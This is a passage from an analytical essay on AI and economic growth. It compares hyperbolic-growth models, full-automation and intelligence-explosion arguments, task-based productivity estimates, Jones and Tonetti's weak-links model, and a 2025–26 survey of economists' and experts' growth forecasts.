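Here Y is world output and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential and the doubling time never changes. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster. Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent and makes the next doubling about a third shorter.

Suppose world output followed this equation exactly after 2000. The first doubling took 19 years, so the next would take 13, the one after that 9, then 6, then 4. The doubling times shrink so quickly that an infinite number of them adds up to only 60 years, so output would become infinite in 2060.

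Roodman's full model adds random shocks, to represent events such as plagues and wars, and a small constant drift. Its median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest, and that it could collapse as well as take off, but he doesn't expect output to become infinite.

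Other researchers have fitted similar curves, and the earliest forecasts have already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated, partly as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Instead, population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by more than half. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put the date at 2052, give or take ten years. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) describes the same kind of acceleration in world GDP, but only up to 1973.

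### How far the long record can be trusted

Roodman's figure for world output in 10,000 BC, $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, is an estimated population of 4 million multiplied by an assumed subsistence income of $400 per person. His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), uses error margins of 100 percent for 10,000 BC, 75 percent for AD 1 and 25 percent for 1700.

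The ancient population figures come mainly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." They often inferred a region's population from their view of its economy, so using population to estimate economic growth is partly circular.

Roodman tested whether such errors matter by lowering or raising all the estimates, the oldest ones most. The median date shifted only to 2050 or 2043. But this test moves every estimate in the same direction. If the estimate for AD 1 alone were wrong by a factor of 1.5, which is well within reason, correcting it could change whether the data show growth speeding up after that date.

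The model's results also depend on the starting date of the data. With a series that began a million years ago, Roodman's model implied a 98 percent chance that humanity would never take off. He prefers to start in 10,000 BC, partly because by then language had changed how ideas spread.

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, questioned the smooth curve. He argued that the data do not show the growth rate rising in proportion to output (B = 1). Roodman replied that B only has to be above zero for growth to keep accelerating, but conceded that growth may have sped up in separate episodes, all of which may be in the past.

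The curve fits modern data worst, even though they are much better than the earlier data. Roodman tested his model by fitting it to the data before each date and forecasting the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, while all four figures since 1990 were low in the forecast range. On the curve that reaches infinity in 2047, world output grows by nearly 8 percent a year from 2019 to 2026, more than twice the actual rate.

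The American record is an even greater problem for the smooth curve. GDP per person has grown at close to 2 percent a year since 1870, while the world economy became many times larger. If a larger economy were enough to raise growth, that rate should have risen.

Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains both records with the theory that ideas get harder to find. For most of history, higher output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. This loop could make growth accelerate even as ideas became harder to find. In the 19th and 20th centuries, people in richer countries began having fewer children. Higher output no longer produced more people, and growth stopped accelerating.

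I find no better reason to take the ancient record seriously, and it also limits what the record can show.

Growth should accelerate again only if something restores the feedback loop. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in human fertility, unless machine intelligence can substitute for human labour.

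### How full automation could speed up growth

In most growth models, each additional machine adds less output than the last because firms cannot build workers to run them. If machines could do every job, including research and building more machines, firms could build labour like any other capital. Doubling the number of machines would then double output, with no shortage of workers to slow growth.

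Some of the additional output would pay for more machines and some for more research. Better technology would raise the output of every existing machine, and that extra output would pay for still more of both. Ideas would keep getting harder to find, but the number of machines doing research would keep growing.

A small example shows when this feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Suppose output equals the number of machines multiplied by the level of technology, machines never wear out, and the economy spends fixed shares of output on new machines and on research. At the start, the stock of machines grows by 5 percent a year and technology by 1.7 percent. Ideas get harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated for the United States (φ = −2 in the idea production function, with λ = 1).

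| Year | Machines | Technology | Output | Output growth a year | Doubling time in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7% | 10.4 |
| 30 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 14% | 5.2 |
| 45 | 64 | 4 | 256 | 31% | 2.6 |
| 52.5 | 512 | 8 | 4,096 | 70% | 1.3 |

By year 30 technology has doubled, so keeping it growing at the same percentage rate takes eight times as much research. But output and research spending are both 16 times as large, so technology's percentage growth rate doubles. The same thing happens in the next 15 years, and again in the 7.5 after that. Output would become infinite in year 60, so one of the assumptions has to fail before then.

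How long the sequence takes depends on the starting growth rates. If machines and technology both grew ten times as fast at the start, the whole sequence would take six years. Roodman also gives an example with steeper growth, in which technology is as easy to build up as machines and output rises from 1 to 4 to 36 in two generations.

If technology stopped improving, output in the example would grow by 5 percent a year forever, doubling every 14 years. That would be a large increase in growth, but not an explosion. The economists Trammell and Korinek reviewed several kinds of models and similarly concluded that automating all production would raise growth dramatically by itself, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

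### The main forecasts since 2021

Davidson wrote his 2021 report to check a colleague's forecast. According to Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra had estimated an 80 percent chance that by 2100 AI would make world output grow by 20 to 30 percent a year. Davidson asked whether such fast growth was plausible, given 150 years of steady growth at the frontier. His answer depends on the loop between output and ideas. Higher output no longer leads to more people, but AI could restore the loop by doing the work those additional people would have done.

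In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, both then at Epoch AI, also thought growth about ten times faster than today's was plausible if AI could do most human work, but they thought nobody should be highly confident of it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bolder forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024), writing that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more. He compared the change to the Industrial Revolution but did not derive the figure from a model. He thought AI systems might be able to do AI research by about 2027, and that millions of automated researchers would then solve the remaining problems in automating everything else.

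Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, combines the steps in one simulation. Investment buys computing power and better algorithms, which let AI do a larger share of tasks, and the additional output funds more investment. Users choose how much computing power full automation requires, so the model produces a range of scenarios rather than a single forecast. The results depend heavily on this value, which nobody knows.

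The slides *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) start from Aschenbrenner's claim that automating AI research would be enough to produce explosive growth. Their full paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. It identifies two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better technology directly improves research. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, which pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

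With only one kind of technology, the condition can take this form:

λ × (t + e) > 1 − φ

When technology improves by 1 percent, t is the percentage by which research effort rises directly, and e is the percentage by which it rises because output is higher. The right-hand side, 1 − φ, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the example above, t is 0, e is 4 and 1 − φ is 3, so growth accelerates. With many sectors, the condition has to add up each sector's effects on all the others.

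In a simple simulation matched to recent trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and assume 5 percent automation in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity, the point at which output becomes infinite, within six years of that automation. This suggests that growth might begin to accelerate before AI has automated most of the economy, though the result does not give a calendar date.

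The simulation depends on how fast AI software improves and how much of that improvement comes from research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* studies the case in which AI systems improve their own software while the number of computers stays fixed. It compares the growth rates of software efficiency and research effort, and finds that efficiency has probably grown faster. If efficiency grows faster than research effort, each doubling of effort more than doubles efficiency, and progress accelerates.

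Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adds a second requirement. AI systems must become more efficient at the research tasks they can already do, and they must also learn the remaining tasks quickly enough that the work left to humans doesn't limit progress. Tadepalli estimates the return to research at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52), and both must stay above 1. Software progress becomes self-sustaining in 49 percent of his simulations.

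That is close to even odds. Most of the uncertainty that better data could remove is about the rate of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. The six-year result therefore depends on one interpretation of recent AI progress, and other interpretations that fit the data could lead to no explosion. Even a software explosion would not raise GDP until people or machines used the better software.

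*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the gap between high and low growth forecasts to whether forecasters assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a human can. AI researchers usually expect AGI, but most economists do not include it in their forecasts. Some low estimates consider only the abilities of models such as GPT-4, from 2023. A forecast of 30 percent growth and a forecast of 2.1 percent may therefore be based on different technologies.

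### Slow and fast takeoff

Forecasters also disagree about how suddenly growth would speed up. In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test that uses only doubling times. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast otherwise.

A four-year doubling requires growth of 19 percent a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100 percent. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be far outside modern experience. In a slow takeoff, unlike a fast one, people would see several years of extraordinary growth before output doubled in a single year.

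The example economy has a slow takeoff because it completes its first four-year doubling in year 39, before its first one-year doubling begins in year 54. Roodman's curve is also slow by this test, with a four-year doubling from about 2034 to 2038 and a one-year doubling starting in about 2044. Hanson's next mode could produce a fast takeoff, because a new sector that doubled every two weeks would grow from too small to notice to larger than the rest of the economy in a few months.

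In the discussion of Garfinkel's paper, Christiano considers an automated sector that doubles every one or two years. Once it makes up 10 percent of the economy, it adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later about 10 points. He thinks this would probably still be a slow takeoff, because the automated sector and the rest of the economy depend on each other.

### Energy, experiments, regulation and demand

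Machines need energy and materials, which research cannot create from nothing. O'Neill and colleagues warn that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment. Efficiency gains might not help much, because people tend to respond to cheaper production by producing more. When Roodman added natural resources to one of his simulations, the growing economy used them up and output collapsed.

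The usual reply is that physical limits are real but distant. People use roughly one ten-thousandth as much energy as Earth receives from the sun. If energy use grew with output at 30 percent a year, it would reach that total in about 35 years, after some 13 doublings. Scarce resources also do not have to stop growth from accelerating. If scarcity weakens the effect of new machines, so that doubling them multiplies output by only 2^(1 − γ), growth in the example still accelerates when γ is below one-third. This reply addresses the claim that explosive growth is physically impossible, but environmental damage could still become severe long before energy ran out.

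Experiments are a harder problem because a clinical trial has to wait for patients to recover or relapse, and AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. Tadepalli's model omits the computing power needed for experiments, and he notes that a shortage could prevent a software explosion. Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not change their result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. AI researchers could also choose better experiments and run more at once, although running trials in parallel does not shorten any one of them. Roodman accepts that such delays rule out infinite output, but he thinks output could still become enormous.

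Governments could restrict AI in medicine, law or transport and refuse permits for power stations and factories. Aschenbrenner argues that such rules would slow adoption but not stop AI from automating AI research, which would be enough to start the feedback. Competition between countries might also weaken the rules, since a country that allowed automation would grow much faster than its rivals. But Trammell and Korinek's finding suggests that if automated research is not enough by itself, rules that keep machines out of ordinary production could prevent explosive growth. The simulation with 5 percent automation in other sectors suggests that such rules would have to be very strict.

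The last objection is that people may prefer human nurses, teachers and musicians even when machines can do the work as well, and that they may run out of things they want more of. One reply is that GDP includes investment as well as consumption, so output could grow very fast for a time while machines mostly built other machines. Another is that people have always found new things to buy as they grew richer. Neither reply fully answers the objection if people spend a rising share of their income on human work, because growth in total output would then depend increasingly on the part of the economy that machines had not sped up.

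## Forecasts built on tasks and bottlenecks, 2024 to 2026

Most economists' forecasts start from the tasks that AI can do now or may do soon, and estimate how much output would rise if it did them more cheaply. Their estimates range from under 0.1 to almost 2 percentage points of extra growth a year for a decade. Related models examine how much the tasks AI cannot do would hold back the rest of the economy.

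### The task method and Acemoglu's calculation

The method treats the economy as a long list of tasks, each with a share of total cost. If AI makes some of them cheaper, the economy can use the saved resources to produce something else. For small changes, the gain in TFP is:

gain in TFP ≈ share of tasks affected × labour saved per task × labour's share of cost

The best-known calculation of this kind is by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimates that about 20 percent of work, weighted by pay, consists of tasks that AI could affect. Firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks. On these, AI saves 27 percent of labour costs, and labour makes up slightly over half of total cost:

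0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.53 ≈ 0.0066

TFP would therefore be 0.66 percent higher after ten years. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, summarise this result as a gain of less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Acemoglu lowers the ten-year gain to 0.53 percent because the experiments behind the 27 percent figure covered fairly easy tasks, and he expects smaller savings on harder ones.

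Every input is debatable. "Affected" usually means that a language model could speed up a task, not that anyone will use one for it. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas cites the most widely used estimate, a 2023 finding that about 80 percent of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected and 19 percent could have at least half affected. The 23 percent figure comes from research on computer vision, while most of the other inputs are about language models. The 27 percent figure is an average from two early experiments, one on professional writing and one on customer support.

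### Larger answers from the same method

Because the method multiplies its inputs, moderate changes to each can together produce a very different result. If AI affected 50 percent of tasks instead of 20, firms found half of those uses profitable, and the saving per task doubled, the gain would be 11 times as large, or about 7 percent over ten years.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel reached almost that figure in *AI and Growth* (2024). They kept Acemoglu's framework but questioned some of his empirical choices, and calculated a gain of about 0.7 points a year. Their range is 0.07 to 1.24 points, with Acemoglu's result at the bottom. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* (2024) combines similar evidence with assumptions about how fast firms adopt AI, and estimates a gain of 0.25 to 0.6 points.

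Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a much higher estimate in November 2025. It had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 of its conversations would have taken without AI. The estimated time saving averaged about 80 percent, three times Acemoglu's figure. If the whole economy adopted such models over ten years, labour productivity would grow 1.8 percentage points a year faster. But people bring Claude the tasks it is good at, and the estimate leaves out the time they later spend checking or correcting its work. In January 2026 Anthropic lowered the figure to about 1 point after allowing for tasks that Claude fails to complete.

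*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) gives the highest estimate based on an experiment. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short professional tasks, averaging 26 minutes, unaided or with one of 13 language models. Expert graders scored the results, and good work earned double pay. People with AI earned 81 percent more base pay per minute, and their average grade rose from 3.3 to 3.9 out of 7.

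Merali then compared older and newer models. Each year of progress cut the time per task by about 8 percent. Ten more years at that rate would cut task time by a further 57 percent, whereas Acemoglu's calculation keeps the saving fixed. Using Acemoglu's framework with improving models, Merali estimates that AI could raise American productivity by about 20 percent over the next decade.

The table compares these forecasts, including the Penn Wharton Budget Model's. The third column adds each boost to a 2 percent trend, as if the boost were permanent. The last column shows how much sooner the economy would reach each later level of income if the boost ended after ten years.

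| Forecast | Boost in points a year | Doubling time in years if the boost lasts | Time gained if it ends after ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No boost | 0 | 35 | none |
| Acemoglu | 0.07 (TFP) | 34 | 4 months |
| Penn Wharton | 0.15 (GDP) | 33 | 9 months |
| OECD | 0.25–0.6 (TFP) | 27–31 | 1 to 3 years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 (TFP) | 26 | 3 years |
| Anthropic, first estimate | 1.8 (labour productivity) | 19 | 9 years |
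| Merali | 1.8 (productivity) | 18–19 | 9 years |

The rows are not exactly comparable. A rise in TFP also leads firms to invest more, so output per hour eventually rises about 1.5 times as much as TFP. Adjusting for this narrows the gap between the low and high estimates slightly, but they still differ more than tenfold.

The high estimates depend on a large extrapolation from single tasks to whole jobs. In Merali's experiment, the gain was $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing, but only $0.34 on tasks that required several steps with other software, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Participants had a chat window with few tools, so the result may understate what AI agents can do. Acemoglu's figure may be too low because it assumes that AI in ten years will save no more time per task than the models of 2023 did.

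The task method measures how much more cheaply an economy could make what it already makes. It does not count new products or faster research.

### Why tasks can hold each other back

Multiplying shares by savings works for small changes but not for very large ones. When one task becomes extremely cheap, the effect on total output depends on how easily more of that task can make up for less of others. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is 1 or more, unlimited output of a single task is enough to make total output unlimited. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and the tasks that improve slowly, which Jones calls weak links, limit total output.

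The idea comes from economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model, which is named after the rubber O-rings whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If the O-rings failed, the launch would fail even if every other part worked perfectly.

The arithmetic for σ = 0.5 is the same as for average speed on a car journey. If a driver could instantly cover a stretch that now takes a third of the travel time, the trip would take two-thirds as long, and average speed would rise by only 50 percent.

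For any σ below 1, Jones and Tonetti derive the effect of making tasks with cost share s infinitely productive:

new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. With σ = 0.5, the formula gives (1 ÷ 0.98)^1, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti assume that all cognitive work that people could do remotely makes up one-third of GDP, or half of labour income. With σ = 0.3, the formula gives 1.5^0.43 for this work, a gain of 19 percent (their draft prints 18). The table shows how strongly output depends on σ, with current output set to 1.

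| Share of the economy made infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One-third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One-half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

In the summer of 2026, Jones published an example in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which now makes up half of all inputs. GDP rises by 19 percent in the example, which the journal's managing editor describes on his blog, Conversable Economist (2026). The 19 percent rise matches the table's figure for σ = 0.2, a more pessimistic value than the 0.3 in the March draft.

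The formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, which implies that the people AI replaces produce nothing afterward. This has little effect on the result for software but a large effect when AI replaces half of all labour. If those people moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, with no additional capital, the same model with σ = 0.3 would give a gain of about 48 percent instead of 19 percent.

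Spread over 20 years, a gain of 19 percent would lift a 2 percent growth rate to about 2.9 percent, and a gain of 48 percent would lift it to about 4 percent. The doubling time would fall from 35 years to 24 in the first case and 18 in the second. So even on the weak-links view, automating all cognitive work could double the growth rate for two decades, if displaced workers found equally productive jobs.

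### Weak links in past growth

Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti built a model of past automation to find out how quickly weak links disappear. In the model, either people or machines do each task, and a firm switches to machines when they become cheaper.

The switch itself adds nothing to productivity, because at that moment the two cost the same. The gain comes later, since machines keep improving and people barely do. A worker threshing grain by hand in 1950 was about as fast as one in 1900, but a combine harvester gets better with every model. In the equation for TFP growth, machines' faster improvement counts in proportion to capital's share of income:

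TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share × machines' lead over people

For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the March draft puts baseline growth at −0.1 percent a year, capital's average share at 0.35 and machines' lead at 3.6 points a year. Together these give 1.2 percent a year, which matches measured TFP growth. Nearly all of that growth came from machines, because the baseline, which covers people getting better at their tasks and every other source of TFP, is close to zero.

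Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, at least 87 percent of later TFP growth would not have happened. The work machines already did would have become so cheap that it hardly counted in total cost, while human work, which improved slowly, would have limited output.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) uses the same reasoning to explain why having 100 million times more transistors on a desk has not made anyone 100 million times more productive. A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. The reasoning also suggests that AI may simply be the next technology to keep growth from falling below 2 percent, as electricity, engines and computers may have done before it.

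### Two simulations of future growth

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. Ideas get harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated. The latest full draft, version 0.4 of March 29, 2026, has two main simulations. One continues the historical pattern of private business. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

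| | Historical pattern | Whole economy like the computer industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth in 2020, when the simulation starts | 2% (doubling in 35 years) | 4.2% (17 years) |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 (28 years) | above 6% by 2030 (under 12 years), nearly 10% by 2040 (under 8 years) |
| GDP per person | 13% above the old trend by 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

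The two figures for the historical pattern are slightly inconsistent. Ending up 13 percent above trend after 40 years requires average growth of 2.3 percent, and since growth starts at 2 percent and rises gradually, it should pass 2.5 percent well before 2075. With either figure, the change over the lifetime of a person born in 2020 would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in growth. In the computer-industry case, the break would already be visible, but the American economy has not grown by 4 to 6 percent a year since 2020.

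Each simulation has three versions of the distant future. If machines eventually do all tasks, output becomes infinite. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually settles at 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve, and output per person doubles every 139 years. In the middle version, the share of tasks that people do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Under the historical pattern, the three versions are almost identical for the next 75 years, so whether AI can ever do the last few percent of tasks makes almost no difference to growth this century.

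The middle version depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi, but not the φ of the idea production function). If output rises by 1 percent, some of it pays for research, which eventually raises output by a further Φ percent. When Φ is below 1, each round of this feedback is smaller than the last and growth settles at a steady rate. When it is above 1, the rounds get bigger and growth explodes. With population growth of n, the steady rate is:

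long-run growth = Φ × n ÷ (1 − Φ)

Under the historical pattern, Φ is 0.95. With population growth of 1 percent a year, GDP per person eventually grows by 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 percent a year, although it takes centuries to approach that rate. The result is extremely sensitive to Φ, since long-run growth would be 4 percent at 0.8 and would explode at 1.05. In the computer-industry case, Φ is 2.06, and output becomes infinite 23 years after the start in a simplified calculation without weak links. Weak links delay this until about year 40.

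The projected long-run growth rate has changed from draft to draft, but every version so far shows a slow start. In version 0.3, of January 2026, Jones and Tonetti projected output 19 percent above trend by 2060, and Φ was above 1, so growth under the historical pattern would eventually explode. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde 2026), which summarizes a talk they gave that February, puts infinite income about two centuries away with full automation. Jones's slides of May 1 show slightly faster growth than the March draft for the historical pattern and much faster growth for the computer-industry case, which reaches 13 percent by 2040.

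### Evidence on the elasticity of substitution

Jones and Tonetti justify their σ of 0.3 with studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers. Sebastian Gechert and colleagues reviewed many such studies and argue for an average elasticity of 0.3. The estimates in two more recent papers are 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. All these estimates should be higher than σ, because a firm can respond to cheap machines by giving them new tasks, whereas σ applies to a fixed list of tasks. The studies are therefore good evidence that σ is below 1, but not that it is 0.3 in particular.

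The exact value of σ matters. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula that links Φ to σ and the pace of automation. All else equal, a σ of 0.1 gives a Φ of about 0.8 and long-run growth of 4 percent. With a σ of 0.5, which is well within the range of the studies, Φ is 1.3 and growth explodes even if automation only continues at its historical pace.

Their other evidence is the share of income that goes to the owners of computers. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent of business output during the boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent, even though computing power kept multiplying. If σ were above 1, the share should have risen.

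But a fall from 4.3 to 3.0 percent is small. If computing had become 100 times cheaper and firms had found no new uses for it, a σ of 0.3 would have cut the share to about 0.2 percent. New uses must have offset almost all of the effect of the fall in price. This fits the model, in which machines keep taking over tasks, but it also shows that the spread of computers to new tasks mattered about as much as σ.

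The ease of substitution may also change over time. In *AI and Scale* (2026), a model of computer vision, each firm must pay a fixed cost to train a system before it can replace any labour. Large firms adopt first, so by 2035 the technology reaches only 23 percent of firms but 60 percent of employment. The elasticity between labour and AI starts above 1 and later falls below it, while labour's share of income falls and then recovers. This elasticity differs from σ, but the pattern suggests that early data on AI could make workers look easier to replace than they later prove to be.

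### Automation rates from ChatGPT

No official statistics record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to produce estimates. The tool listed tasks that each industry had needed since 1950 and that people could in principle have done, such as engine assembly in car making. It then estimated how far firms had automated each task at ten-year intervals. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. In a typical year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

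Much of the historical argument depends on this rate. When Jones and Tonetti halved it, their minimum estimate of machines' lead over people fell from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. That would remove most of the evidence that machines, rather than people, drove TFP growth. They call the use of ChatGPT the main "weak link" in their results and plan to repeat the exercise many times to measure its error, though this would show only whether ChatGPT's answers are consistent, not whether they are right.

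The calculation also assumes that firms first automate the tasks on which labour is most expensive. Jones and Tonetti base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines, while walking and handling objects are easy for people but hard for machines. The assumption is plausible for the past, and it fits language models well, since firms used them for programming before plumbing.

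### Whether capable AI would remove the weak links

The critics mostly accept the mathematics of weak links but expect AI to take over the tasks that still depend on humans much sooner than in the model. In the model, machines have a fixed pattern of strengths and weaknesses across tasks. New ideas improve their performance on every task by the same proportion, so the tasks they are worst at take very long to automate. This describes specialised machines well, since improving a combine harvester does not help it run a kindergarten. But an AI system that could learn most jobs, with a robot body for the physical ones, would take over many tasks at nearly the same time.

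Bayesian Investor, an investment blog, makes this case in a reply to a talk by Jones. Its author expects robots to match a typical person at general labour by about 2030 and growth to reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest case. He expects AI to surpass people by about 2030 at any job that growth depends on, even those Jones and Tonetti consider safe for decades, such as rewiring an old building. They therefore disagree mostly about when robots will be good enough. He cites the rapid rise in the length of computer tasks that AI can complete, and recent research on robot dexterity. The evidence from computer tasks is strong, but he has to assume that the trend carries over to physical work.

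Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, suggests several changes to the model. Companies have a huge incentive to direct research at whatever task is holding them back, but in the model, research improves machines at every task. AI might also make ideas easier to find by helping scientists search and combine earlier work. And the model doesn't separately include AI that improves AI, or digital workers that companies could add as fast as they could build the computers to run them.

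Of these, directed research seems the most damaging to the slow forecasts, because it would speed up the tasks that limit growth. But companies had an incentive to direct research at those tasks throughout the period Jones and Tonetti measured, so its effect is already part of the historical pace of automation. For automation to go faster than that, AI has to make hard tasks easier to automate than they used to be. Coey does not offer an alternative forecast, and he admits that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them.

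He also points out that AI can help people with a task instead of replacing them. The model excludes this by assuming that a computer never makes a worker better at a task the worker still does. Merali's experiment measured this kind of help. The quality of the AI models' own output rose steadily with the computing power used to train them, but the quality of what people produced with their help did not. The people using the better models had become the bottleneck. Removing them might raise quality, as the critics would predict, but companies would first have to trust the models to work alone.

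*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which machines learn tasks from data. In one case, growth explodes once the economy can keep accumulating capital, even though the share of tasks that people do shrinks more and more slowly, and wages stagnate.

Jones expects AI to change the world far more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He disagrees with the optimists about whether this will take five years or thirty. His example of slow change is self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after they completed a desert race in 2005. He also warns that the harms could arrive sooner than the benefits, because growth requires strengthening nearly every link in a chain of tasks, while an attacker needs to break only one.

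Even if machines replaced people in every job that matters for growth, other weak links would remain. *Bayesian Investor* predicts that energy would be one of them. The same formula would then apply, with σ measuring how well an economy can make do with less energy, and growth would depend on how fast robots could build power stations.

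## What economists, official forecasters and markets expect

Growth models can produce almost any forecast of AI's effect on growth, depending on their assumptions. Surveys and official projections show which assumptions experts find believable. Market prices are also implicit forecasts, because expecting very fast growth should change how investors lend, borrow and build.

### The survey by Karger and colleagues

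Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 "superforecasters" with unusually accurate prediction records, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

Respondents gave probabilities for three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. A level counted as reached only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone used it.

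| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Economists' average probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day; unloading dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
| Moderate | Almost all software jobs that take five days; driving anywhere people can | 47% |
| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks better than people; years of research in months or days | 14% |

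They then forecast average GDP growth for 2025–29 and 2045–49, first based on everything they believed and then assuming rapid progress. The table gives the median forecasts, with doubling times in brackets.

| Group | 2025–29 | 2045–49 | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5% (28 years) | 2.5% (28) | 3.3% (21) | 3.5% (20) |
| AI experts | 2.5% (28) | 3.0% (23) | 3.7% (19) | 5.3% (13) |
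| Superforecasters | 2.5% (28) | 2.5% (28) | 3.7% (19) | 4.0% (18) |
| General public | 2.4% (29) | 2.8% (25) | 3.5% (20) | 4.5% (16) |

Even if AI outperforms people at most tasks, no group's median forecast comes near 30 percent growth. The forecasts are very uncertain, though. In the rapid scenario, the economists' typical forecast gives an 80 percent chance that growth in 2045–49 will be between 1 and 7 percent.

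These figures are for total GDP, so they are not directly comparable with the 2 percent trend, which is for GDP per person. If the population grows by 0.3 percent a year, as the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects for the next decade, 2.5 percent growth means about 2.2 percent per person, slightly above the trend. The economists' 3.5 percent in the rapid scenario means about 3.2 percent per person, which would double GDP per person every 22 years. Karger and colleagues describe such growth as having historical parallels, because total GDP grew by about 4 percent a year from 1951 to 1973, but GDP per person grew by only about 2.5 percent a year in that period because the population was growing much faster than it is expected to now.

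In the rapid scenario, the economists expect output per hour to grow 4 percent a year in the late 2040s, faster than GDP, because fewer people would work. They forecast that the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one would fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall to AI, equivalent to about 10 million jobs.

### Why economists expect modest growth from capable AI

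The economists most often gave slow adoption as their reason. Many pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing, lower immigration, trade wars, and the time needed to build power stations, data centres and chip factories. Some thought that rapid progress could reduce output, through unrest or a mass exit from work.

Respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these obstacles, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. A few doubted that American GDP would still mean much after such breakthroughs.

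Karger and colleagues also tested whether people disagree mainly about AI or about economics. They fitted a probability distribution to each economist's answers and split the total variance of the growth forecasts for 2025–29 into four parts:

| Source of variance | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
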